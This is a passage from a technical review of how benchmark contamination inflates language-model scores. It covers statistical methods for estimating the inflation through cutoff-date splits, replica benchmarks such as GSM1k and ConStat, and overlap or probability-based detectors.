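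Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked whether models released after February 6 do better on AIME 2025 than their scores on MATH-500, an older set of math problems, would predict. They assume that both scores are S-shaped functions of the computing power used in training, which makes the two logits roughly linear in each other. The regression is

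logit(AIME_m) = α + β logit(MATH_m) + γ after_m + ε_m

where after_m is 1 for models released after February 6, 2025, and 0 for the rest. A positive γ means that the later models do better on AIME than expected.

The researchers kept only the range of MATH-500 scores where the two groups overlap, which left 90 data points. They estimated a positive shift, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). They concluded that there was no clear evidence of inflation, though modest contamination remained possible. If the p-value is two-sided and the estimate roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.4 times the estimated shift.

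The measurement equation shows what γ picks up. Solving it for capability on MATH-500 and substituting the result into the equation for AIME gives

γ = (change in δ on AIME) − β × (change in δ on MATH-500)

where each change is the later group's average minus the earlier group's. MATH-500 is older than every model in the sample, so any of their scores on it may be inflated. If they all have the same inflation, it goes into α and does no harm. If it has grown, it can hide a step on AIME. For example, suppose β is 1.5 and the later models have 0.6 logits of inflation on AIME and 0.4 logits more than the earlier models on MATH-500. Then γ is zero. The test can detect inflation specific to AIME 2025, but it may miss inflation that rises on all math tests together, which would distort a capability index more.

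The shift could also be positive without any contamination, because newer reasoning models may have improved more on hard competition problems than on easier ones. Random error in the MATH-500 logits can also inflate the shift. It lowers the estimate of β, so if the later models are better at math on average, γ absorbs part of their real advantage.

Using release dates instead of training cutoffs biases γ in the opposite direction, making it too small. A model released in March 2025 had probably finished most of its training before the competition. If half of the models released after the competition had never seen the problems, γ would be half the true step.

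Some earlier models may also have seen similar problems. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, most of them among the easier ones.

Their own comparison gives stronger evidence of inflation on the previous year's edition, AIME 2024. They tested AI models on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and used human contestants' results to adjust for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than the human results would predict, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40% higher.

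On HMMT, another competition held each February, the gap between the 2024 and 2025 editions was much smaller. The problems are about equally old, so age can't explain the difference. Balunovic and colleagues suggest that HMMT is less prominent and so less likely to be in training data. An exposure curve therefore probably needs a separate height for each benchmark, or a measure of how widely that benchmark's questions have spread.

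### Splitting questions by date

Other studies compare the same model's results on older and newer questions. If a benchmark adds questions regularly, some will date from before the model's training cutoff and some from after it.

An early example, *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both with a training cutoff of September 2021, on problems from the programming competition site Codeforces and the math puzzle site Project Euler. For problems released before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of passing were 4.5% higher on Codeforces and 47.8% higher on Project Euler for each unit increase in the logarithm of a problem's GitHub appearances, after adjusting for difficulty.

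For later Codeforces problems, the association was zero (95% confidence interval −1.4% to 1.4%). Neither model solved any of the 73 later Project Euler problems. The GitHub result is more convincing than a drop in scores alone, because harder new problems could explain a drop but would not obviously remove the association with GitHub.

*LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark of dated programming problems, gave similar results. A DeepSeek model scored lower on problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o scored lower on problems released from November 2023, its stated cutoff. Scores dropped mostly on problems from the site LeetCode and stayed fairly level on AtCoder problems.

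Zhang and Stadie later applied a stricter test to LiveCodeBench. They compared each model's pass rate in the 160 days before its training cutoff with its pass rate in the 160 days after. Because later contests are harder, they subtracted the difference over the same dates for comparison models whose cutoffs came after the whole test period. A positive number in the table means the model's pass rate fell more after its cutoff than the comparison models' pass rates did over the same dates.

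| Model | Training cutoff | Extra drop, percentage points | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 9.0 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | May 2024 | 0.5 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | July 2024 | 5.1 | No |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | Yes |
| Kimi-K2-0905 | December 2024 | −0.2 | No |

Near a score of 50%, 9 percentage points is about 0.36 logits. If LiveCodeBench had a slope of 1 on Ho and colleagues' scale, that would look like eight months of capability growth.

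The GPT-4o result is the more reliable of the two positive ones. It held when the researchers divided the problems by difficulty, whereas the Claude 3.5 Sonnet result then fell just short of significance. The GPT-5 result is a reason for caution about the method, because the comparison models improved more on newer problems than GPT-5 did. This violates the assumption that only leakage makes a difference at the cutoff.

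The results near zero are evidence against a large step, but not against a gradual rise. In a comparison of 160 days on each side of the cutoff, the illustrative step curve would lower a score near 50% by about 15 points, the curve that levels off by 3 and the straight line by 1. The margins of error for the three models with nonsignificant results are plus or minus 6 to 8 points, so the test would probably miss both gradual curves. Delays in collecting web text also weaken the test, because a model may have seen little about problems released just before its cutoff.

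Other recent comparisons have mixed results. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports that all three models it compares score higher on problems from before the cutoff, by 1.01 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.44 for o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. Only about a fifth of the problems came out after Gemini's cutoff, and they may differ in difficulty from the earlier ones. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent decline on recent exams. *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark, shows no sudden change by release year for six model configurations, but each point on its curves averages all problems from a given year onward, which would obscure a modest change at a cutoff.

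The way questions are written can also affect whether scores drop after a model's training cutoff. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write 1,643 multi-step questions from dated math and physics papers. Eight AI models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and on average scored 2.2 percentage points higher. They also blanked out words in the abstracts of math papers and had models fill them in. On one set of these questions, graded by an AI judge, three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs. Rewriting LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions also removed the clear drop for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

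Zhang, Dev and colleagues stress that the absence of a drop doesn't rule out contamination. Having seen the same text may help a model on one kind of question but not another, so two benchmarks of the same age can have different inflation even if they draw on the same sources.

For questions about events, a drop in performance after the cutoff may not be due to leakage at all. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on forecasting questions that were all settled at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the training data could not have contained the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. The researchers attribute this to models legitimately knowing more about the period close to their cutoffs, knowledge that slowly goes out of date. A simple comparison of older and newer questions would count this advantage as inflation.

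### Why exposure is hard to measure

Even stated cutoffs are approximate. LiveCodeBench lists GPT-4o's cutoff as November 2023, while Zhang and Stadie use October. For Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, Zhang and Stadie found only a year, 2026.

A model may also see newer material in the later stages of training, when developers teach it to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problem. OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff, as Roberts and colleagues note. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) notes more generally that a model's stated knowledge cutoff is not a complete record of its training documents. In that study, GPT-4.1 did 1.6 percentage points better on periods it may have seen in training, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to 8.5. The researchers declined to conclude from this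 that their benchmark was free of contamination.

A benchmark's publication date can be misleading too. DebugBench, a test of fixing faulty code, came out after the training cutoffs of all the models in *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024), so the formula gives them zero exposure. But it uses older LeetCode problems, and the models may have trained on them and their solutions. For such a benchmark, r_b should be the date of the source material, and a benchmark with mixed sources needs a date for each question.

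Private tests may have no useful publication date. Cruz and Aji (2026) argue in *LLM Olympiad* that any test set that exists before training begins is potentially exposed. Balunovic and colleagues point out that the creators of a private benchmark may also give some companies access, in which case exposure depends on the developer as well as the date.

Easier new questions can hide the effect of exposure, just as harder ones can imitate it. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suspect that recent papers yielded easier questions, which might explain why their models improved after the cutoff. Human results or comparison models can correct for changes in difficulty, but comparison models do not always respond to new questions in the same way, as the GPT-5 result showed.

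Finally, developers can remove test questions from training data. DeepSeek-Coder's developers, for example, reported filtering out data from HumanEval, MBPP, GSM8K and MATH. Famous older benchmarks are the easiest to identify for removal, so inflation on them could shrink with age while inflation on obscure ones grows. However, only two of the models in *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* had documentation that mentioned a decontamination strategy. An analyst could multiply the exposure curve by the share of copies that a developer fails to remove, but outsiders rarely know that share.

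### How errors in the cutoff date flatten the curve

Random errors in a predictor usually make its estimated effect too small. If recorded exposure equals true exposure plus an independent random error, the estimated slope of a straight-line curve, λ, tends toward

λ × Var(true exposure) / (Var(true exposure) + Var(error))

Suppose true exposure has a standard deviation of one year and the errors have a standard deviation of six months. The estimated slope is then 80% of the true one, so a true slope of 0.15 logits a year is estimated as 0.12. If capability growth and inflation together total 0.55 logits a year, the analyst will estimate capability growth at 0.43 instead of the true 0.40.

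The loss could be larger in a full capability index. The capability and difficulty terms absorb much of the variation in exposure, because a later cutoff increases exposure to every benchmark that was already public. If the remaining variation and the remaining error both had a standard deviation of 0.3 years, the estimated age effect would shrink by half.

With a step curve, a wrong cutoff puts some questions on the wrong side of the step. If a share p of the questions recorded as exposed are really new to the model, and a share q of those recorded as new are really exposed, a true step of size s shrinks to

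s(1 − p − q)

Results for GPT-5.5 show this on real data. Zhang and Stadie compared its forecasts of past events with forecasts that earlier GPT models had made before the outcomes were known. Relative to those forecasts, its accuracy score fell by 0.078 at its documented cutoff of December 2025 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), which they interpret as a sign of leakage. They then moved the assumed cutoff and calculated how large the fall should look if the documented date was right.

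| Assumed cutoff | Predicted fall | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days too early | 0.042 | −0.017 |
| 30 days too early | 0.070 | 0.052 |
| Documented date | – | 0.078 |
| 30 days too late | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| 60 days too late | 0.007 | 0.005 |

If the cutoff is placed one month too late, the measured fall halves, and at two months it almost disappears. The first row is unreliable because only 18 questions came before that date. Zhang and Stadie also found changes of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff, so some of the smaller numbers could be due to chance.

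Some errors in training cutoffs do not flatten the curve. If newer models have more exposure than recorded because their developers kept adding recent data, their extra inflation will seem to come from fewer years of exposure than it did, and the estimated slope may be too steep. If an analyst replaces a missing cutoff with the average for similar models, the error may leave the slope of a straight line unbiased, but it will still make a sudden jump look gradual.

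A Bayesian model can treat each cutoff as unknown instead of fixing it at the stated date. The prior would be narrow for a model with a well-documented cutoff and wide for one like Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the release date as an upper limit. If the priors describe the errors well, this largely corrects the flattening of the age effect but widens the effect's credible interval.

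## Re-created and altered tests as direct measurements of inflation

Analysts can also measure inflation without knowing any training cutoffs, by giving an AI model both the original benchmark and a new replica. The model's capability is the same on both tests, so if it does better on the original, either its score there is inflated or the replica is harder. Most of the effort goes into ruling out a harder replica.

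### The likelihood for a pair of tests

Suppose model m answers y_o of n_o questions correctly on benchmark b and y_r of n_r questions on the replica. If the questions are independent, each count follows a binomial distribution:

y_o ~ Binomial(n_o, p_o), with logit(p_o) = a_b(θ_m − D_b) + δ_mb

y_r ~ Binomial(n_r, p_r), with logit(p_r) = a_b(θ_m − D_b) − h_b

Here h_b is how much harder the replica is, in logits, and it has the same value for every model. Subtracting the second logit from the first gives

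logit(p_o) − logit(p_r) = δ_mb + h_b

Capability, difficulty and slope all cancel if the two tests have the same slope, so the analyst can estimate this gap without a capability index. Otherwise the gap changes with capability, which the analyst could mistake for a change in inflation over time.

The gap has a standard error of approximately

√(1/(n_o p_o(1 − p_o)) + 1/(n_r p_r(1 − p_r)))

Suppose a model scores 60% on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K and 54% on a replica with 1,205 questions. The logits are 0.41 and 0.16, so the gap is 0.25, with a standard error of 0.08 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. If the replica had only 100 questions, the standard error would be 0.21 and the same gap could easily be noise. A six-point drop is also larger in logits near the ceiling. A fall from 95% to 89% is 0.85 logits, with a standard error of 0.16 for the original test sizes.

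The likelihood determines only the sum of a model's inflation and the replica's extra difficulty, δ_mb + h_b. If three models show gaps of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 logits, the gaps could be entirely inflation, or the replica could be 0.5 logits harder and only the third model inflated, by 0.4. If every model takes the same replica, an error in its difficulty cancels when the analyst compares models, so it doesn't affect the growth rate.

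To find the absolute level of inflation, the analyst needs test-takers with no inflation, because their gap estimates h_b alone. These test-takers can be people who have never seen the benchmark or AI models trained before it was published. If they are people, the analyst must also assume that whatever makes a test harder for humans makes it equally harder for AI. Testing more models doesn't reduce an error in h_b, because the same error affects every model.

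### ImageNet and GSM1k

The best-known early replica comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting from years of work on the same test sets, because gains on the old tests went along with even larger gains on the new ones.

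The paired likelihood supports this reading. Suppose there is no inflation and a new test is 0.6 logits harder for every model. A model that scored 70% on the old test will score 56%, and one that scored 80% will score 69%. The drops are 14 and 11 points, so the better model's lead grows from 10 points to 13. Equal inflation in every model would produce the same numbers, but inflation that was larger in better models would have reduced the better model's lead.

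*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a replica of GSM8K. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, working from GSM8K examples that needed a similar number of steps. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded problems where the answers differed. After a further audit and the removal of some problems to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 problems remained.

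Much of the effort went into checking that GSM1k and GSM8K were equally hard. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked the odd one out 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, and 4.36 from GSM1k. This suggests that GSM1k is slightly easier, but with so few people the difference has a standard error of about 0.4 problems, so GSM1k could be slightly harder. The number of problems solved in 15 minutes also depends on speed, so it doesn't convert into logits.

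GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two language models trained on data from before GSM8K, scored about the same on both tests. But models this old can solve very few such problems, and when scores are near zero, a small gap in percentage points can be a large gap in logits. For example, the difference between 2% and 3% is 0.4 logits.

The largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. Almost every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, and Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama models showed the same pattern more weakly. Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. If GSM1k were uniformly harder than the original, every family's scores would have dropped, so greater difficulty can't explain the difference between families. A model with an inflated score could still have real skill. Phi-2, for example, lost 6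 points but solved more than half of the new problems.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. Its developer may have removed GSM8K questions from its training data, but Zhang, Da and colleagues doubt that Mistral would have done this only for its largest model. They think it's more likely that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. If so, inflation on an easy benchmark will shrink as models improve, even if developers never clean their data.

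For the best models, the lack of a drop in score is weaker evidence against inflation than it seems. If a model scores 95% on both tests, its estimated gap is zero, but the 95% interval extends about 0.36 logits in each direction. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, 0.36 logits is almost eight months of growth at Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year.

Replicas also go out of date. The researchers kept GSM1k private but committed to publishing it by June 2025, and any model trained after its publication may have it in its training data. An index that covers several years therefore needs a series of replicas, each with its own h_b. Suppose the 2026 replica is 0.2 logits harder than the 2024 one, and the analyst doesn't know this. Inflation will then seem to have grown by 0.2 logits in two years, and the corrected growth rate will be too low by 0.1 logits a year. Old open-weight models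 can link the replicas. Their parameters don't change, so the difference between one model's scores on the two replicas measures the difference in difficulty.

### Comparing a model with reference models

A replica may be harder for weak models but not for strong ones, and a single value of h_b can't capture that difference. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) use a curve instead in *ConStat*. They give both tests to about 20 reference models and add an imaginary model that guesses at random. They then pair the scores on the two tests by rank, highest with highest and so on, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs. For any other model, the curve predicts the original score from the replica score, and they count any excess of the actual score over the prediction as contamination. Repeating the calculation with resampled models and questions gives a lower bound on the excess and a p-value.

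In their illustration, a model scores 60% on the replica and 72% on the original. For the reference models, the original is much harder than the replica, and the curve predicts a score of only 37% on the original. The estimated inflation is therefore 35 points, compared with 12 from simple subtraction.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested ConStat on 61 models that they had trained on half of a benchmark's questions or on rephrased versions of them. They measured the true inflation as the drop in score on the other half. ConStat's estimates accounted for 94% of the variation in this inflation, and it detected 98% of the contaminated models, compared with 71% for the best of five alternatives.

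Among ordinary models, the largest excess on newly written questions was 8.3 percentage points, for Mistral-7B-v0.1 on GSM8K (95% lower bound 4.5). Llama-3-70B had an excess of 7.6 points on ARC, a science test (lower bound 4.6). Both excesses are roughly a third of a logit.

The estimate depends on which replica the researchers use. With rephrased versions of the original questions, they found no inflation in any reference model. Among models they had trained on GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new questions as with rephrased ones, because what the models had memorized still helped them solve the rephrased questions. Rephrased tests can therefore miss more than half of the inflation.

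A replica can also be too different from the original. When MathQA, another mathematics test, served as the replica for GSM8K, Phi-2's excess was 39 points. The researchers suspect the answer format caused this, because GSM8K lets a model reason before it answers, while their MathQA setup required it to choose an option immediately. If so, MathQA is not equivalent to GSM8K, and most of those 39 points shouldn't be included in δ_mb.

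ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models, as Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge. That is enough to rank models tested against the same reference set, but it can mislead when studying how inflation grows over time. Suppose the reference models of 2024 have 0.2 logits of inflation on average, and an updated set in 2026 has 0.6. A typical model from each year will have an estimated inflation of zero, so the estimates will miss the increase of 0.4 logits. To measure growth, the reference set has to stay fixed. Even then, if the stronger reference models are also more inflated, the curve will include some of their inflation as if it were a difference in difficulty.

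### MaxxBench and altered coding tasks

Long coding tasks take much more work to write than arithmetic problems, which is a reason to alter existing ones instead. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo did this in MaxxBench, released in October 2026, which is the source of the 89 altered coding tasks mentioned earlier. The originals come from the benchmark DeepSWE. One kind of change was to require lowercase filenames, and they updated the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that many agents' scores fell sharply, and it repeated the comparison with two models in November.

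DeepSWE was already designed to limit contamination. Epoch AI explains that its 113 tasks are original and that nobody has merged their solutions into the public projects they concern. A model is therefore unlikely to have trained on the solutions through those projects' ordinary code, though it may have trained on the tasks themselves or similar ones after their release.

The next table converts the November results into logits.

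| | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in logits | Standard error, counting attempts | Standard error, counting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The researchers ran each original task four times and each altered task twice, for up to 356 and 178 attempts per model. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the smaller standard errors probably understate the uncertainty. The larger ones count each task only once, but they ignore that each altered task is paired with its original, and this pairing makes the comparison more precise. Results for individual tasks would show which standard errors are closer to correct.

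The scores very likely fell, but the likelihood doesn't determine how much of the fall is due to inflation (δ_mb) and how much to the altered tasks being harder (h_b). The two gaps differ by 0.26 logits, with a standard error between 0.3 and 0.5, so they could easily be equal. The results would fit well if the altered tasks were about 0.7 logits harder and neither model had any inflation. The replication didn't test people or clean models, whose results could have ruled this out.

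### Whether altered tasks are harder

Changing the starting code can make a task harder even for a model that has memorized nothing. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents each task twice with the same tests, starting once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier changes. Across 1,996 pairs, the agents' solve rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own changes. Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed earlier tests, so this gap isn't an estimate of h_b for MaxxBench. Some of the gap may also come from the agents' familiarity with the developers' code, since the repositories are real.

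Rewritten tests can also depend on details that the task description leaves out. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, searched coding benchmarks for tests that require a specific name or file path that the description omits and an agent couldn't infer. On one benchmark, groups of tests with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one.

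This is a difference of 1.5 logits, larger than either fall on MaxxBench. The alterations would have had to introduce flaws this severe into roughly 40% of the tasks to explain DeepSeek's whole fall, and into about half to explain Kimi's. Ding found that a third or more of tasks were affected on benchmarks whose descriptions came from release notes or language-model summaries, but almost none where authors had written or screened the tasks to fit their tests. Hidden requirements could therefore explain part of each fall, but probably not all of it unless the rewriting was careless.

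Memorization can make an altered task harder than a new one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes another experiment in which researchers edited a task to contradict a rule from its hidden tests, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro kept following the old rule. If the same happens on MaxxBench, a model that remembers the original will do worse on the altered version than on an unfamiliar task of equal difficulty. The gap then overstates δ_mb because it includes the harm from memory on the altered task as well as the benefit on the original.

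A good control would be to write new tasks in original and altered versions and publish neither. No model could have seen them, so any drop in score from the original to the altered version would measure h_b alone. If the public tasks were altered in the same way, the analyst could then subtract h_b from the drop on those tasks.

Another audit looks for unexpectedly high scores on altered questions. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) had copies of a model delete, rewrite and add noise to parts of 100 multiple-choice questions, then had the same model answer from the combined versions. They argue that, on a clean benchmark, the altered versions shouldn't consistently produce higher scores than a faithful copy of the question. Many models did score higher with the altered versions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that scattered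 cues triggered recall of memorized test content.

There are other explanations. Several rewrites may together clarify a question, and a few extra correct answers on 100 questions can be due to chance. More generally, analysts can take either a fall or a rise on altered questions as evidence of contamination, so they need to first establish how the alteration affects the score of an uncontaminated model.

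Newer questions from the same source can serve as a replica without rewriting. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) has 1,000 data-science tasks based on Stack Overflow questions, 904 from before June 2024 and 96 from after it. Pass rates for 16 recent models were 3.5% lower on average for the newer tasks. GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 60.4%, a gap of 0.31 logits, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 59.3% to 63.5%, a gap of −0.18. Each gap has a standard error of about 0.22, nearly all of it from the 96 newer tasks, so adding more old tasks would hardly reduce it. Models released in 2026 may also have trained on questions from late 2024, and *DSEffi-Bench* treats the comparison as a sensitivity check.

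Balunovic and colleagues' comparison of two AIME editions is better calibrated because the human contestants' results provide an estimate of h_b. Few benchmarks have such a reference group.

### From measured pairs to unmeasured ones

Most scores in a capability index will never have a matching replica. A hierarchical prior lets the few measured pairs inform the rest:

δ_mb ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

measured gap = δ_mb + h_b + sampling error

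Here μ is average inflation and τ is its spread across models and benchmarks. With only ordinary scores, the analyst has to assume a value for μ, usually zero. With measured pairs that have a known h_b, the analyst can estimate μ. ConStat treats each model and benchmark separately, so a capability index that shares information across them would extend it.

Suppose eight models have taken a well-calibrated replica. Their average inflation is 0.3 logits, the spread τ across models is 0.2, and each measured gap has a standard error of 0.1. A model with a measured gap of 0.6 gets an inflation estimate of 0.54, with a 95% credible interval from about 0.36 to 0.72. A model that hasn't taken the replica gets an estimate of 0.3, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.7. Testing 80 models instead of eight would barely narrow the interval for an untested model, because inflation would still vary across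 models with spread τ.

Extra pairs are more useful for estimating the growth rate. An error in μ affects every unmeasured score, and more pairs reduce that error. Differences between individual models matter less because they partly cancel when the analyst fits a line through many models. With only two pairs, as in the MaxxBench replication, the data barely constrain τ, so the result will depend mostly on the prior for τ.

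The transfer is safe only if measured and unmeasured scores are alike, apart from random variation. Researchers tend to replicate famous benchmarks that they already suspect, so μ may be too high for obscure ones. For instance, a μ estimated from AIME would be too high for HMMT.

Inflation estimates can also fail to transfer between models. In the GSM1k results, most Mistral models had a clear gap but Mistral Large had none, so a prior based on its family would have assigned it inflation that the replica didn't show. Analysts usually measure capability growth along the frontier, while many of the clearest gaps are in small open-weight models. Subtracting the small models' average gap from the scores of frontier models released in the same year could therefore remove real progress.

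It would be just as risky to assume that frontier models are clean on every benchmark because they did well on GSM1k. They may have shown no gap there because grade-school problems were easy for them, in which case they could still gain a lot from having seen the answers to a hard test. The analyst can let μ depend on how difficult the benchmark is for each model, but estimating that relationship requires replicas of hard benchmarks as well as easy ones.

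A calibration error can also bias the growth rate if the analyst combines replicas with an exposure rule. Suppose the analyst overlooks that a replica is 0.3 logits too hard, so μ is too high by 0.3. The growth rate wouldn't change if every model received the same correction, but the rule corrects only models trained after the benchmark's publication, so only their scores are lowered by 0.3 logits too much. Over three years, estimated growth on that benchmark would be too low by 0.1 logits a year, and other benchmarks that use the same μ would have the same bias.

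Before using such a prior, an analyst can test it by leaving out all measured pairs from one developer or one benchmark and predicting their gaps from the remaining pairs. If the 95% intervals contain far fewer than 95% of the omitted gaps, τ is too small for that kind of transfer. A test that leaves out random pairs is easier to pass because the remaining data still include other models from the same developer and other results on the same benchmark.

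## Turning contamination detection signals into priors

Few benchmarks have fresh replicas, but analysts can run some contamination detector on almost any AI model and benchmark. A detector looks for traces of test questions in a model's training data or outputs. It may produce a match rate or a p-value, but it doesn't measure inflation in logits, so the analyst has to convert its result first into a probability of contamination and then into a prior on δ_mb.

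### Overlap with the training data

A developer can search its own training data for the test questions. Most such searches compare n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words or word pieces. *IronLLM* (2026), a paper introducing compact language models for real-time use on devices, describes a typical rule. A document's contamination score is a weighted average of question overlap (75%) and answer overlap (25%). The document counts as contaminated if this score reaches 0.8 or if the answer overlap alone reaches 0.5. A document that contains the whole question but none of the answer scores 0.75, just below the threshold, but the developers inspect borderline cases by hand.

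*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) relates overlap to scores using the "estimated performance gain", the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the questions without overlap. It concludes that many prominent model releases understated the effect of contamination, probably because their searches missed leaked questions.

Suppose, for example, that half of a benchmark has leaked, and an AI model gets 90% of the leaked questions and 60% of the others right, for a total of 75%. The true gain from leakage is 15 percentage points. If the search finds only half of the leaked questions, the rest stay in the supposedly clean part. The model then scores 70% on that part, so the estimated gain is only 5 points.

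Overlap can also be common and harmless. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), an 8-gram search flagged 52% of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, with virtually no estimated effect on the score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the search flagged so many questions that the researchers couldn't get a good estimate of the gain. The method assumes that flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard. Well-known facts appear in more documents, and questions about them are easier, so some of an estimated gain may not come from the leak.

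### Duplicates in different words

N-gram searches miss reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* calls a training example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question, whatever its wording. The researchers searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3, covering 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content, to find the closest matches to each question. A language model then judged whether the matches were duplicates.

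They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the Codeforces problems. The best standard decontamination method would have removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

The researchers checked the judge against 190 hand-labeled pairs. It recognized at least 96% of exact or equivalent duplicates, but missed 30% of a looser type of match on Codeforces and 16.5% on MBPP. It accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. They therefore describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds. But the judge examines 100 matches per problem, so at a 5.5% error rate, a problem with no duplicates would almost certainly get at least one false match. A second, stronger judge rechecked the flagged pairs, which must have removed some of these errors. For Codeforces, a safer figure is the 28% of problems whose single closest match is a duplicate.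 The MBPP result is more secure, because about 40% of the close matches were duplicates.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark's questions and tested it on both halves. They used several types of semantic duplicate for MuSR (reasoning about short stories) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). The table shows one type for each.

| Accuracy | Before | Exact copies: trained half | Exact copies: other half | Semantic duplicates: trained half | Semantic duplicates: other half |
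|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 39.2% | 36.2% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.1% | 53.6% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised accuracy about as much as exact copies did. On ZebraLogic they barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy to 28%. Olmo 3's original training data contained exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic test, which makes that comparison harder to interpret. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates did not produce comparable gains on any of the three benchmarks.

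A second experiment used a more realistic share of duplicates. The researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR questions, four for each question. In three AI models, accuracy on the other 125 questions was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after the same training without duplicates. This is about half a logit, or most of a year's growth at Ho and colleagues' rate if the benchmark's slope is 1.

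That effect is hard to apply to other benchmarks. The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because accuracy fell in the run without duplicates.

The gain extended to MuSR questions that the model had not trained on, so scores on a fresh MuSR replica would probably rise too, leaving little or no gap. A prior on δ_mb based on replica gaps would miss this kind of gain. The researchers call the gain shallow because scores on TrueDetective, a related benchmark, stayed flat. This is only weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective.

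### Unusually probable text

People who cannot see a language model's training data can examine the probabilities it assigns to a text. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) applies three tests of a model's familiarity with a benchmark. The first, Min-K% Prob, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely words or word pieces in a question. If even those are fairly probable, the model may have seen the question before. The second compares the probability of the benchmark's questions in their published order with their probability in shuffled orders. The third hides a wrong answer option and checks whether the model can fill it in.

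Researchers often report a detector's accuracy as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen clean one. A useless detector has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one has 100%.

Membership inference attacks try to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (February 2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested them on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings. One cause was that the models had seen a very large dataset only a few times. Another was that text outside the training data often shares a lot with text in it. Some earlier detectors had seemed to work only because their seen and unseen texts came from different periods.

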